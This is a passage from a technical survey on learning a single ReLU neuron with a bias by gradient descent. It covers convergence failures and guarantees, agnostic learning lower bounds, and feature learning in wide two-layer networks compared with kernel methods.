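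A bias is a weight on a constant input, so we can append a 1 to every input and write x = (x̃, 1), with w = (w̃, b_w) for the learner and v = (ṽ, b_v) for the target. The neuron is then max(0, w·x) again, and the loss F and its gradient keep their old form. But the earlier proofs require inputs that spread out around the origin in every direction, and these inputs do not vary in the new direction.

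### Failing half of the time

When inputs are spread evenly over a ball around the origin, gradient flow without a bias reaches the target from almost every start, but with a bias it can get stuck. Suppose the learner draws every weight, including the bias, uniformly between −1 and 1, and the ball has a small radius ε. For an input x̃ and non-bias weights w̃, w̃·x̃ is at most ε√d, so a bias below −ε√d keeps the neuron at zero on every input. The gradient is then also zero, and the full weight vector w never changes. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this happens with probability 0.45. In general, the probability is more than 1/2 − ε√d (Theorem 3.1).

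Starting the bias at zero, a common choice, avoids this failure but not the one in Theorem 3.2. In that theorem, the ball can have any radius r, the target has ṽ = (1, 0, …, 0) and b_v = −(r − r/(2d²)), and w̃ starts in a uniformly random direction. The target is active only on a thin cap at one end of the ball, where x_1 is nearly r and the other coordinates together have length at most r/d. The first coordinate of a random unit vector w̃ is negative half of the time, and its size is typically about 1/√d. On the cap, this coordinate contributes about −r/√d to w̃·x̃ and the others add at most r/d, so the neuron is inactive there. Every input that activates the neuron therefore has the label zero. Gradient flow shrinks w̃ without turning it and lowers b_w, and the loss never falls below F(0), the loss of always predicting zero. As d grows, the probability of this outcome tends to at least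 one half.

In this example the failure costs almost nothing, because the cap holds so few inputs that F(0) is exponentially small in d. Other inputs make it expensive. Put half of the probability on the outermost part of the cap, where x_1 > r − r/(4d²), and spread the rest evenly over the remainder of the ball. The same argument applies, and the neuron gets stuck at a loss of at least r²/(64d⁴), which can be as large as one likes if r is large. (The paper gives the order as r/d², apparently without squaring the output.)

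### A flat cone

Vardi and colleagues then list every point at which the gradient vanishes, apart from the origin, where F has no derivative. If the inputs fill a ball of radius c with a density of at least some β > 0, Theorem 4.2 gives these:

- w = v, the target itself;
- w̃ = 0 with b_w < 0;
- w̃ ≠ 0 with −b_w/‖w̃‖ ≥ c, which puts the neuron's hyperplane outside the ball.

All of these except v are neurons that output zero on every input, so their loss is F(0). They fill a cone of positive volume, so a random start can land inside it. Without a bias, the only candidates are v and the origin.

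To see why there are no others, split the inputs that activate w by whether they also activate v:

∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ E[1(w·x ≥ 0, v·x ≥ 0)·(w·x − v·x)²] + E[1(w·x ≥ 0, v·x < 0)·(w·x)²].

The right-hand side is positive whenever w differs from v and is active on more than a negligible set of inputs. Gradient flow therefore always brings w closer to v, even in the runs that fail. In those runs, w stops in the flat cone or at its edge before reaching v.

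The bias can move the wrong way while this happens. For example, suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the target has ‖ṽ‖ = 1 and b_v = −2, and w̃ is very short and at right angles to ṽ, with b_w = 0. The descent direction then has components 0.0114 along ṽ, 0.0034 along w̃ and +0.0042 in the bias. The bias moves up, away from −2, but the turn of w̃ towards ṽ more than offsets this.

With Gaussian inputs, the gradient in the cone is exponentially small rather than exactly zero, because every hyperplane has some inputs beyond it. A neuron whose hyperplane is 8 standard deviations from the origin is active on about 6 inputs in 10¹⁶, so it will hardly move in finite-precision arithmetic.

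### Starting below the zero predictor

All the bad points share the loss F(0), so a learner that starts below F(0) and never goes up cannot end at any of them. Theorem 5.2 turns this observation into a rate. Assume that ‖x‖ ≤ c, that the density of the inputs along any direction is at most c', that both constants are at least 1, and that ‖v‖ = 1 with the bias included. Suppose that F(w_0) ≤ F(0) − δ for some δ > 0, and set

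γ = δ³/(432·(‖w_0‖ + 2)³·c⁸·c'²).

With any step size η ≤ γ/c⁴, gradient descent then satisfies

‖w_t − v‖² ≤ (1 − γη)^t·‖w_0 − v‖².

The proof starts by expanding the square in the loss:

F(w) = F(0) + ½·E[max(0, w·x)²] − E[max(0, w·x)·max(0, v·x)].

If F(w) is at least δ below F(0), the last average must be at least δ. The product inside it is at most ‖w‖·c² and is zero unless both neurons are active. Both are therefore active at the same time with probability at least δ/(c²‖w‖), an overlap that was missing in the second failure.

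On the overlap, each input contributes (w·x − v·x)² to the inequality above. This contribution is small only if the input lies close to the hyperplane where the two neurons have equal outputs, and the density bound c' limits how many inputs lie that close. The proof discards a thin slab around the hyperplane, keeps at least a third of its lower bound on the overlap, and obtains ∇F(w)·(w − v) ≥ γ‖w − v‖². A small enough gradient step then shrinks the distance between w and v by a constant factor.

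The remaining part of the proof shows that the loss stays below F(0) − δ. Small gradient steps normally lower a smooth loss, but the gradient of F changes abruptly near the origin. The first part of the proof rules this region out, because an overlap of δ requires ‖w‖ ≥ δ/c². Away from the origin, the gradient changes at a bounded rate, so the loss falls at every step with the stated step size.

### A short random start

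Theorem 5.4 shows how to get below F(0) without knowing v. Start with b_w = 0 and a w̃ of length ρ. In the expansion of the loss, the term that raises it grows with ρ², while the overlap term that lowers it grows only with ρ. If ρ is small enough, the overlap wins. When w̃ and ṽ are at most 135 degrees apart,

F(w) ≤ F(0) + ρ²c²/2 − ρM, with M = α⁴β·sin³(π/8)/(256c).

Here α and β are the radius and the density from the earlier spread assumption, now applied to x̃ alone. The target's bias must satisfy

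−b_v/‖ṽ‖ ≤ α·sin(π/8)/4 ≈ 0.096α.

Positive biases always meet this condition, and negative ones meet it if they are small enough.

Setting ρ = M/c² lowers the loss by at least M²/(2c²), and Theorem 5.2 applies with δ = M²/(2c²). By Corollary 5.5, gradient descent from such a start converges to v with probability 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), which is the probability that a random direction lies within 135 degrees of ṽ.

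A direct calculation shows how short the initial vector must be when the inputs are Gaussian, ‖ṽ‖ = 1, and the initial vector is orthogonal to ṽ.

| Target bias b_v | Inputs on which the target is active | F(0) | Starts below F(0) if ρ is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.038 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

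A longer start can work too: the six-step example without a bias began well above F(0) and converged all the same.

### Very negative biases

The condition on b_v is tight up to a constant factor, since the thin-cap example violates it only by such a factor. For Gaussian inputs, though, α can be any number, so for any ε > 0 we can choose α large enough that every target with a more negative bias than the condition allows has F(0) < ε (Remark 5.6). Gradient descent then either converges to the target or stops at a loss of F(0), which is below ε. The table shows that with ‖ṽ‖ = 1, only targets with b_v above about −3 have F(0) above 0.0001.

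The α and β in this argument depend on ε but not on d, though they can still be extreme. To cover biases down to −2, α must be about 21, and β, the two-dimensional Gaussian density at that distance, is about 2·10⁻⁹⁶. The guaranteed number of steps scales as β⁻¹², so Remark 5.6 proves convergence for such neurons, but its bound on the number of steps is too large to be useful.

### Do the two halves concern the same neuron?

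Vardi and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially a separation" between random features and gradient descent. The qualifier is needed because gradient descent may stop at the zero predictor instead of the target. The lower bound does not specify the hard neuron's bias, which might be very negative. A constant ε doesn't settle that case. When the neurons in the theorem of Kamath and colleagues are scaled down to unit norm, the squared error must be of order d⁻⁶, so ε has to shrink with d and α has to grow. The guarantee remains polynomial in d, but substituting these values into its constants gives an exponent in the thousands.

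A simple reflection, which the paper does not use, avoids the problem. For every number z, max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), and therefore

max(0, w·x + b) = (w·x + b) + max(0, −w·x − b).

If b is negative, the neuron on the right has a positive bias, and the rest is a linear function of x. Suppose that p fixed features could fit every neuron in the class with b ≥ 0. Adding the constant function and the d coordinates of x would give p + d + 1 features that fit every neuron in the class, whatever its bias. Kamath and colleagues proved that fitting the whole class takes exp(Ω(d)) features, so p must also be exponential in d. Any smaller set of fixed features therefore fails to fit some neuron with b ≥ 0, and Corollary 5.5 covers that neuron.

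The hard neuron's bias can't be very large either. For d = 100, as calculated earlier, its hyperplane must lie within about 8 standard deviations of the origin. The learner can also find the right scale by dividing the labels by their root mean square. For b ≥ 0, the mean square of the labels is between ½ and 1 times ‖v‖², so this brings ‖v‖ to between 1 and √2.

For any random features whose distribution does not depend on the target, there is a neuron with a non-negative bias and a norm of at most 14d³ that requires exponentially many features to approximate, even with an expected squared error just below 1/2. Gradient descent from a random starting point with a small norm finds the same neuron in polynomially many steps, with probability exponentially close to 1. The gradient descent result assumes exact labels, the gradient of the population loss, and inputs of bounded length, whereas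 the lower bound is for Gaussian inputs. Vardi and colleagues state that the gradient descent proof extends to Gaussian inputs, but they do not write this out.

### How many steps?

They do not work out the number of steps in terms of d either, but their constants determine it. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so c² is about d + 1. Then M is proportional to 1/c, δ to c⁻⁴, γ to c⁻²⁰ and the step size η to c⁻²⁴. The squared distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − γη per step, and γη is proportional to c⁻⁴⁴, or d⁻²². With α = 2, which gives the best constant for a non-negative bias, reducing the squared distance by a factor of e takes about

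2·10⁵⁸·d²² steps.

For d = 100 this is about 10¹⁰². Reaching the accuracy in the lower bound takes up to 38 such reductions, or about 10¹⁰⁴ steps. That is polynomial in d but far more than any computer could carry out.

Gradient descent actually needs far fewer steps. Near v, the gradient is approximately a fixed matrix times w − v, and this matrix is easy to calculate for Gaussian inputs. If b_v = 0, its smallest eigenvalue is 0.10 in every dimension, so with step size 1 the squared distance to v falls by a factor of e in about five steps. If the bias is fixed at zero instead of learned, the distance halves at every step. Learning the bias is slower because, where the neuron is active, raising the bias slightly has much the same effect on the output as making the slope slightly steeper. At b_v = −2 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0004, and reducing the squared distance by a factor of e takes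 about 1,300 steps of size 1.

Most of the factor d²² comes from bounding w·x by ‖w‖·‖x‖. For Gaussian inputs, this bound grows like √d, while the standard deviation of w̃·x̃ is only ‖w̃‖. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, keep the structure of the proof but replace the bound on ‖x‖ with bounds on the fourth moments of w·x and v·x, which do not grow with d. The overlap probability and γ then no longer depend on d. Their theorem covers Gaussian inputs and targets whose relative bias |b_v|/‖ṽ‖ is at most some constant. With a step size of order 1/d and exact labels, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε within order d/ε steps, with at least constant probability over the random initialization. The hard neuron requires accuracy of order d⁻⁶, which takes about d⁷ steps, up to powers of log d for its slightly larger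 bias.

A second theorem by Vardi and colleagues (6.2) covers Gaussian inputs directly. It requires b_v ≥ 0, ‖ṽ‖ = 1 and a start within distance 1 of v with b_w ≥ 0. The factor c⁴⁴ disappears, and the number of steps grows with the square of E[‖x̃‖⁴], which is about d⁴. However, b_w has to start close to b_v, so the learner needs to try several starting values. If w̃ has length 1/√d and its cosine with ṽ is at least 1/√d, which about one random direction in six achieves, the starting bias can be off by up to 1/√d. For d = 100 and biases between 0 and 8, 40 evenly spaced starting values are enough, with a few random directions for each, and the learner keeps the run with the lowest loss. This extends the result from bounded to Gaussian inputs with a polynomial amount of computation. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*,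 search over both the norm and the bias in a similar way. For a target accuracy of ε, they only try biases up to order √log(1/ε), since beyond that range the zero function or a linear fit is good enough.

### Learning from one example at a time

All these rates are for the exact gradient. Awasthi and colleagues also give guarantees for gradient descent on a finite sample. Vardi and colleagues expected their results to extend to stochastic gradient descent with techniques from Yehudai and Shamir's analysis of neurons without a bias, but left this to future work.

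If the learner may drop the factor 1(w·x ≥ 0) from the gradient, as GLMtron does, the earlier proof for GLMtron also works one example at a time and allows a bias. When ‖x‖ ≤ 1, each update lowers the squared distance to v by at least the squared error on that example. Starting from w = 0, the squared errors therefore add up to at most ‖v‖², however long the sequence is and whoever chooses the inputs. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves a similar bound for a neuron without a bias. When ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ‖x‖ ≤ 1, an efficient algorithm has a total squared loss of O(1) in any dimension. This result doesn't assume anything about how the inputs are spread out, so one coordinate can be constant, and its weight is then a bias.

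Gaussian inputs have squared length about d, so the total becomes about d·‖v‖², and the average over n examples is at most d·‖v‖²/n. For the hard neuron, ‖v‖² is at most of order d⁶·log d, so on the order of d⁷·log d examples reduce the average squared error to a small constant.

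## What happens when the labels do not come from a neuron?

Real labels rarely come from a single neuron, even with independent noise on top. In agnostic learning the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner competes with the neuron that fits them best. Let OPT be the smallest value of

E[(max(0, w·x + b) − y)²]

over all w and b, usually with a limit on ‖w‖ and in many papers with b = 0. A learner can aim for a loss of at most OPT + ε, or settle for C·OPT + ε with some constant C.

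Suppose the labels have mean square 0.5, ε = 0.01 and C = 6. The additive and constant-factor goals are the same when OPT = 0. If OPT is 0.001, the additive goal allows a loss of 0.011 and the constant-factor goal allows 0.016. If OPT is 0.1, they allow 0.11 and 0.61, and 0.61 is worse than the loss of 0.5 from always predicting zero. A constant-factor guarantee is therefore informative only when some neuron fits the labels well.

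Both goals need assumptions about the inputs. Without any, achieving even C·OPT is computationally intractable for every constant C, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) note in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*. With standard Gaussian inputs, one goal is much harder than the other.

### Matching the best neuron

Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019), in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve OPT + ε for Gaussian inputs. They started from learning a parity of k unknown bits out of d from noisy labels. The best algorithm they knew of for this problem takes about d^(0.8k) time.

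This becomes a problem about neurons if we multiply each bit by the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian variable. The inputs are then standard Gaussian, and their signs are the original bits. We rescale the labels to 0 and 1, delete one coordinate and run the agnostic learner on the rest. If the deleted coordinate belongs to the parity, the labels are independent of the remaining coordinates, and no neuron without a bias has a loss below 1/2 − 1/(4π), about 0.42. If it does not belong, some neuron has a loss 2^(−O(k)) below that bound. A learner with ε smaller than this difference can identify the k bits one at a time. Since k is of order log(1/ε), the learner must take time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))) if noisy parities are as hard as people believe.

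The result for gradient descent does not depend on this belief. The gradient of the squared loss is an average that does not involve the labels minus the average of y·1(w·x ≥ 0)·x. An algorithm that uses the labels only through approximate averages of y·g(x), for functions g that it chooses, is called a correlational statistical query algorithm. Parities are orthogonal, so each of these averages gives very little information about which parity generated the labels. The argument covers gradient descent on the whole loss but not stochastic gradient descent on single examples, and it applies only to learners that output a neuron.

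Two papers from June 2020 removed this last restriction and raised the exponent from log(1/ε) to a power of 1/ε. Their results cover all statistical query algorithms, which can use approximate averages of any bounded function of x and y. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

The main idea is to remove from the labels whatever makes a neuron easy to find. When a neuron generates the labels, the average of y·x points along v. Arbitrary labels can lack this component and every other one of low degree. For example, take a unit-norm neuron without a bias, drop its Hermite components up to degree 12, and rescale what is left to mean square 1. A small multiple of the neuron still fits these labels slightly better than zero does, with a loss of 0.998 instead of 1, so a learner with ε = 0.001 has to achieve some of that improvement. But the labels for two directions with a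 cosine of 0.1, which is typical for random directions when d = 100, have a correlation of at most 10⁻¹⁴, which makes the direction hard to find, as it was with the sawtooths.

A general statistical query algorithm could still exploit how the size of the labels varies with x. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020), in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, prevented this by using only two label values, C and −C. They constructed a step function of v·x that is orthogonal to all polynomials up to degree k but has correlation at least 1/poly(k) with the neuron. Any statistical query algorithm that achieves error OPT + ε then needs d^(c/ε^c') queries, or a tolerance below the inverse of that number, for some positive constants c and c'.

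The sawtooth argument does not apply to gradient descent, which may learn each neuron in a sum without learning the sum. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) uses the fact that an agnostic learner can learn the sum. The learner is repeatedly trained on what the current predictor leaves unexplained, and a small multiple of the neuron it returns is added to the predictor each time. The proof uses a version of this procedure to learn sums of ReLUs passed through a further activation function, for which lower bounds already existed. For any fixed ε, a statistical-query algorithm with tolerance d^(−(1/ε)^b) therefore needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, for a constant b below 1/2. The argument extends to every activation function that is not a polynomial.

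The statistical query model covers most known learning algorithms, but not all possible ones. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) instead proves that achieving error OPT + ε is hard under a cryptographic assumption, so the result applies to any efficient algorithm.

### A kernel method that does as well

Least squares over all polynomials of degree ℓ is a kernel method, with the kernel (1 + x·x')^ℓ for instance, and it reaches OPT + ε for Gaussian inputs. Suppose that some polynomial of degree ℓ approximates the best neuron with root-mean-square error η. By the triangle inequality, that polynomial fits the labels with a squared error of at most

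(√OPT + η)² = OPT + 2η·√OPT + η²,

and the least-squares polynomial does at least as well. The middle term makes arbitrary labels expensive. For a unit-norm neuron without a bias and OPT = 0, degree 4 is enough for a squared error of 0.01. If OPT = 0.1, guaranteeing 0.11 this way takes degree 32. In 100 dimensions the number of polynomial terms rises from 4.6 million to more than 4·10³⁰.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that gradient descent cannot do substantially better than polynomial regression. They measured the excess ε in root-mean-square error, for which polynomial regression has complexity d^(O(ε^(−4/3))). Every correlational algorithm, including gradient descent, has complexity at least d^(Ω(ε^(−4/3))), so it can improve on polynomial regression by at most a constant factor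 in the exponent. The lower bound for general statistical query algorithms is d^(Ω(1/ε)), so a method other than polynomial regression or gradient descent could still be faster.

For the additive goal, then, gradient descent has no proven advantage over kernels.

### Settling for a constant factor

The constant-factor goal is much easier. For Gaussian inputs and neurons without a bias, a single average achieves it. Let v be the weight vector of the best neuron and e = y − max(0, v·x) its error, so E[e²] = OPT. Since E[max(0, v·x)·x] = v/2, the vector

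ŵ = 2·E[y·x] = v + 2·E[e·x]

differs from v only by 2·E[e·x]. In any unit direction u, E[e·(u·x)] is at most √OPT by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so ‖ŵ − v‖ ≤ 2√OPT.

Now compare the two neurons on an input x and its mirror image −x. Their squared differences on the two inputs add up to at most ((ŵ − v)·x)². The mean squared difference is therefore at most ‖ŵ − v‖²/2, or 2·OPT. Adding root-mean-square errors gives

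loss of ŵ ≤ (1 + √2)²·OPT ≈ 5.8·OPT.

With a suitable step size, ŵ is the result of Soltanolkotabi's single gradient step from w = 0.

Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, proved the first guarantee of this kind, for a much wider class of inputs. They assumed mean zero, identity covariance and a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), which covers the Gaussian and, after rescaling, the uniform distribution on any convex body. Their algorithm is GLMtron, which they interpret as gradient descent on a surrogate loss whose gradient is

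E[max(0, w·x)·x] − E[y·x].

This loss is convex for any inputs, and under their assumptions it is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Matching the first moments E[y·x] therefore forces w to be close to v, as in the Gaussian calculation. The algorithm needs about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach O(OPT) + ε.

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, analyzed gradient descent on the squared loss itself, starting at zero. For ReLU, they proved that it reaches a loss of O(√OPT) + ε when the inputs and labels are bounded and the inputs satisfy Yehudai and Shamir's spread condition. This is weaker than O(OPT) + ε, since √OPT is 0.1 when OPT is 0.01. For strictly increasing activations such as the leaky ReLU, they proved O(OPT) + ε without the spread condition. They did not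 know whether the square root for ReLU was a limitation of gradient descent or only of their proof.

Later work improved both the sample size and the assumptions. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma credit papers from 2022 and 2023 with reaching O(OPT) + ε for neurons with a non-negative bias from about d examples, up to powers of log(1/ε). Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, is one of them. It covers a broad family of activations under milder conditions on the inputs than earlier work. Sharpness means that the gradient keeps pointing towards the solution, with a strength that grows with the distance, until w is about as close as the noise permits. In the Gaussian case above, the surrogate gradient satisfies

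∇·(w − v) ≥ ½‖w − v‖² − √OPT·‖w − v‖,

so each small step brings w closer to v as long as the distance exceeds 2√OPT.

Combining the two kinds of learner can also get closer to OPT. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues find w with GLMtron and then split the inputs into three regions according to w·x. They predict zero where w·x is very negative, fit a linear function where it is large, and fit a polynomial of degree O(1/η³) in the strip around the kink. This achieves error (1 + η)·OPT + ε in time polynomial in d for any fixed η, but the predictor is no longer a neuron.

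### Very negative biases

The calculation with E[y·x] breaks down when the best neuron is rarely active. Guo and Vijayaraghavan give a one-dimensional example, here with specific numbers. The neuron is max(0, x − 4), which is active on about 3 inputs in 100,000. The labels equal its output for x ≥ 0, but for x < 0 they are 0.0002 instead of zero. The neuron has a squared error of 2·10⁻⁸, about 150 times lower than that of always predicting zero. Yet E[y·x] is negative, because the neuron contributes 3.2·10⁻⁵ and the incorrect labels contribute −8·10⁻⁵, so a gradient step from zero moves w in the wrong direction. Small errors on many inputs hardly affect the squared loss, but their contributions to E[y·x] add up.

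Awasthi and colleagues had proved a constant-factor guarantee for gradient descent when the bias is bounded by a constant. For arbitrary biases, Guo and Vijayaraghavan proved that no efficient correlational algorithm can reach C·OPT + ε for any constant C, then gave an efficient non-correlational algorithm that does. For each bias b in its search, the algorithm keeps only examples with |y| ≥ 1/|b|, which discards the false labels in the example above, and finds the direction in which the remaining inputs vary most. Starting from that direction, it runs a modified gradient descent that gives more weight to inputs far out along w, as if the Gaussian were centred nearer the region where the neuron is active.

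*Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently achieves a constant-factor approximation for every non-decreasing activation with bounded slope. Its algorithm is a version of GLMtron that adds Gaussian noise to the data and gradually reduces the noise. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know the activation function.

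The strongest result for ReLU neurons with a negative bias, by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, reduces the number of labels needed by letting the learner choose its inputs. If the best neuron is active on a fraction p of inputs, a learner given random examples needs on the order of d/p labels to find it, even when the labels are exact, because it needs about d examples with non-zero labels. A learner that chooses its inputs needs about 1/p labels to find one active input and then about d more near it. For d = 100 and a relative bias of −3, that is roughly 800 labels instead of 74,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm achieves this saving with arbitrary labels and guarantees O(OPT) + ε, and they prove that the number of queries is close to the minimum.

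### How much misfit the gap can survive

Independent zero-mean noise only adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't close the gap between kernels and gradient descent. Frei and colleagues show that gradient descent still reaches OPT + ε with such noise, under the same conditions on the inputs. Misfit that depends on x in an arbitrary way can do more than add a constant. For Gaussian inputs and a unit-norm neuron without a bias, the bounds above show how large this misfit can be while the gap remains.

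Suppose that a set of fixed features cannot fit the neuron with a squared error below κ, and that the labels differ from the neuron by a mean square of δ. The features then have a root-mean-square error of at least √κ − √δ on the labels, while the single gradient step has at most (1 + √2)·√δ. The gradient step is therefore guaranteed a lower error if δ is below κ/12. In 100 dimensions, 2.2 million fixed features leave a squared error of at least 0.005 for some direction of v, so a neuron with 100 weights has a lower error than they do when δ is below 0.0004, or 0.08% of the neuron's mean square. For the exponential gap, this guarantee requires labels much closer to the neuron. The bound of 6·10⁵⁸ features applies at κ = 7·10⁻⁶, so δ must be below 6·10⁻⁷, about a millionth of the neuron's mean square.

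Once the misfit δ exceeds 0.0056, about 1% of the neuron's mean square, the best quadratic polynomial has a better theoretical guarantee than the single gradient step.

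## How does a wide two-layer network learn the neuron?

In the results on gradient descent so far, the learner was a single neuron, like the target. Practitioners train networks with hundreds or thousands of hidden neurons, without knowing that one would be enough. Before training, the hidden neurons of such a network are random ReLU features, and if gradient descent adjusted only the output weights, the lower bounds for fixed features would apply. Any advantage over kernels therefore has to come from training the hidden weights. With Gaussian inputs, we can calculate the first gradient step on those weights exactly.

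### The first step moves every neuron along v

Take a target neuron with ‖v‖ = 1 and no bias, and a network

N(x) = a_1·max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x)

with random w_j of length about 1 and each a_j equal to +1 or −1. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, create the neurons in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the initial network outputs zero on every input. With the loss ½E[(N(x) − y)²], the negative gradient for w_j is then

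a_j·E[y·1(w_j·x ≥ 0)·x].

The same average appears in the gradient for a single neuron. If θ_j is the angle between w_j and v, it equals

(1/2π)·(sin θ_j·w_j/‖w_j‖ + (π − θ_j)·v).

In high dimension, nearly every θ_j is close to 90 degrees, so the step adds about a_j/4 times v to each neuron, plus about 0.16·a_j along the neuron's own direction. The second part comes from the mean of the labels. Subtracting that mean before the step leaves a_j·v/4, with corrections of order 1/√d.

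The updates of all m neurons form the rows of a matrix, which is close to rank one because every row is close to a multiple of v. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proved this for gradients computed from n examples and for smooth activation functions. The difference from a rank-one matrix, measured by the most it can stretch a vector, is at most of order log²(n)/√n relative to the gradient. The shared direction is the average of y·x over the examples.

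With n examples, sampling noise adds a random vector of length about √(0.17·d/n) to each neuron's update. The noise is as long as the useful part of the update, which has length 1/4, when n is about 2.7d, or 270 examples for d = 100. With more examples, the update points closer to v. If the step is large enough that the initial weights no longer matter, a single hidden neuron with the right output weight has a squared error of about 1.4·d/n. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, that error is 0.00014, compared with 0.0113 for a rotation-invariant kernel on the same data.

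### Only one variable left to fit

Once every w_j is close to s_j·v for some number s_j, each hidden neuron approximately computes max(0, s_j·z + b_j), a function of the single variable z = v·x. Fitting the output weights is still least squares on fixed features, but the problem no longer depends on the dimension d.

For a target without a bias, one hidden neuron with b_j = 0 and a positive s_j has the right shape. A target with a bias needs hidden neurons with kinks away from zero. If two hidden neurons have kinks a distance h apart, one on each side of the target's kink, a weighted average of the two equals the target everywhere except between their kinks. Its squared error is at most 0.0083·h³. About 90 neurons, with kinks every 0.09 from −4 to 4, keep the error below 7·10⁻⁶ for any target kink in that range. In 100 dimensions, reaching this accuracy with features fixed in advance required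 more than 6·10⁵⁸ features.

Damian and colleagues turned this into a training procedure:

1. Fit a constant and a linear function to the labels, and subtract them.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay (a term that shrinks the weights) set to cancel the initial weights exactly.
3. Draw new biases from a standard Gaussian.
4. Train only the output weights, with a penalty on their size, and add the linear fit back at the end.

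The theorem covers polynomials of degree p that depend on x through r directions. Up to logarithmic factors, the procedure needs on the order of d²r + d·r^p examples and r^p neurons, whereas kernels need about d^p examples. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, the procedure needs about 10,000 examples and kernels need about 100 million. The target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, must have rank r. A ReLU neuron meets this condition with r = 1, since its averaged matrix is v·vᵀ/√(2π), but the theorem does not formally cover it because it is not a polynomial.

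The d² in this count comes from subtracting the linear fit. For a ReLU target, this subtraction removes the useful term v/4 from the first step and leaves only about (cos θ_j/2π)·v, which has a typical length of 1/(2π√d). Sampling noise is at least that long until the number of examples n reaches about 1.8·d². In 100 dimensions, the subtraction raises the number of examples needed from about 270 to 18,000. Subtracting the linear fit makes more sense for targets with several relevant directions, because the linear part pushes every neuron the same way and would otherwise outweigh the other directions.

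The experiments used inputs in 10 dimensions and a target made of one degree-2 and one degree-4 Hermite polynomial in the same direction, each contributing half of the mean square. The procedure learned both parts, even with only 100 neurons. Random features and the NTK learned only the degree-2 part, which left a loss of one half. Damian and colleagues also kept the trained hidden layer and fitted new output weights to a different polynomial in the same direction. The number of examples this takes does not depend on the input dimension d, because the hidden layer has already learned the direction from the first dataset.

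### How large a single step has to be

Ba and colleagues study a harder regime in which the numbers of examples, neurons and dimensions grow in proportion. With so few examples, random features, the NTK and rotation-invariant kernels cannot beat the best linear predictor, which has a squared error of 0.0908 on a unit-norm ReLU neuron. The network's output is scaled down enough for its weights to move. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden weights, then fits the output weights by ridge regression on a second, independent sample.

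The result depends on the step size. If the step moves each neuron by only a small fraction of its length, the new features do better than the random ones. But for odd activation functions, they cannot beat the best linear predictor, either after one such step or after any fixed number of them. The change to the weight matrix as a whole is large because the neurons move in a coordinated way, but each neuron stays close to where it started.

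A step comparable to the neuron's own length can break the barrier. Each neuron then responds to a multiple of z plus what is left of its random initial weights, which acts like independent Gaussian noise. Averaging over neurons smooths the activation function, and the question is whether the smoothed function can match the target:

τ = the smallest value, over κ, of E_z[(g(z) − E_ξ[σ(κz + ξ)])²],

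where σ is the activation function, g the target's function of z, and ξ a standard Gaussian variable. If n is a large enough multiple of d, the squared error is at most 10τ plus terms that vanish as n/d grows. When σ and g are both the error function erf (an S-shaped curve), κ = √3 undoes the smoothing exactly. In that case τ is zero, and the network's error is of order d/n.

This bound does not always help for a ReLU target. If σ is odd, its smoothed version is odd too and cannot match the even part of the neuron, |z|/2. That part has variance 0.0908, so τ is at least as large as the error of the best linear predictor. Ba and colleagues stress that one step beats kernels only for certain pairs of activation and target. Their network has no biases, whereas Damian and colleagues redraw the biases, which lets the output layer fit functions of z of any shape.

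### The information exponent

For a target g(v·x), the information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which g has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that this exponent determines how many examples online SGD, which uses each example only once, needs to find v from a random start. The ReLU has a degree-1 coefficient of 1/2, so its information exponent is 1.

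To see why the exponent matters, let w have length 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle between w and v. At a random start, c is about 1/√d. A component of degree k pulls w towards v with a strength proportional to c^(k−1), provided the activation function also has a component of that degree. The pull is at full strength from the start for k = 1, but for k = 3 it is proportional to c², which starts at about 0.01 when d = 100.

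Each example also adds noise. With step size η and k = 3, the pull from one example raises c by about η·c² on average. The noise has a squared length of about η²·d, and after rescaling w to length 1 it lowers c by about η²·d·c/2. For the pull to outweigh the noise, η must be below about c/d, which is d^(−3/2) at the start. Each example then raises c by about d^(−5/2), so doubling the initial c takes about d² examples. After that the pull grows and the rest of training is quick. Ben Arous and colleagues found more generally that the initial search uses almost all the data in all but the simplest tasks.

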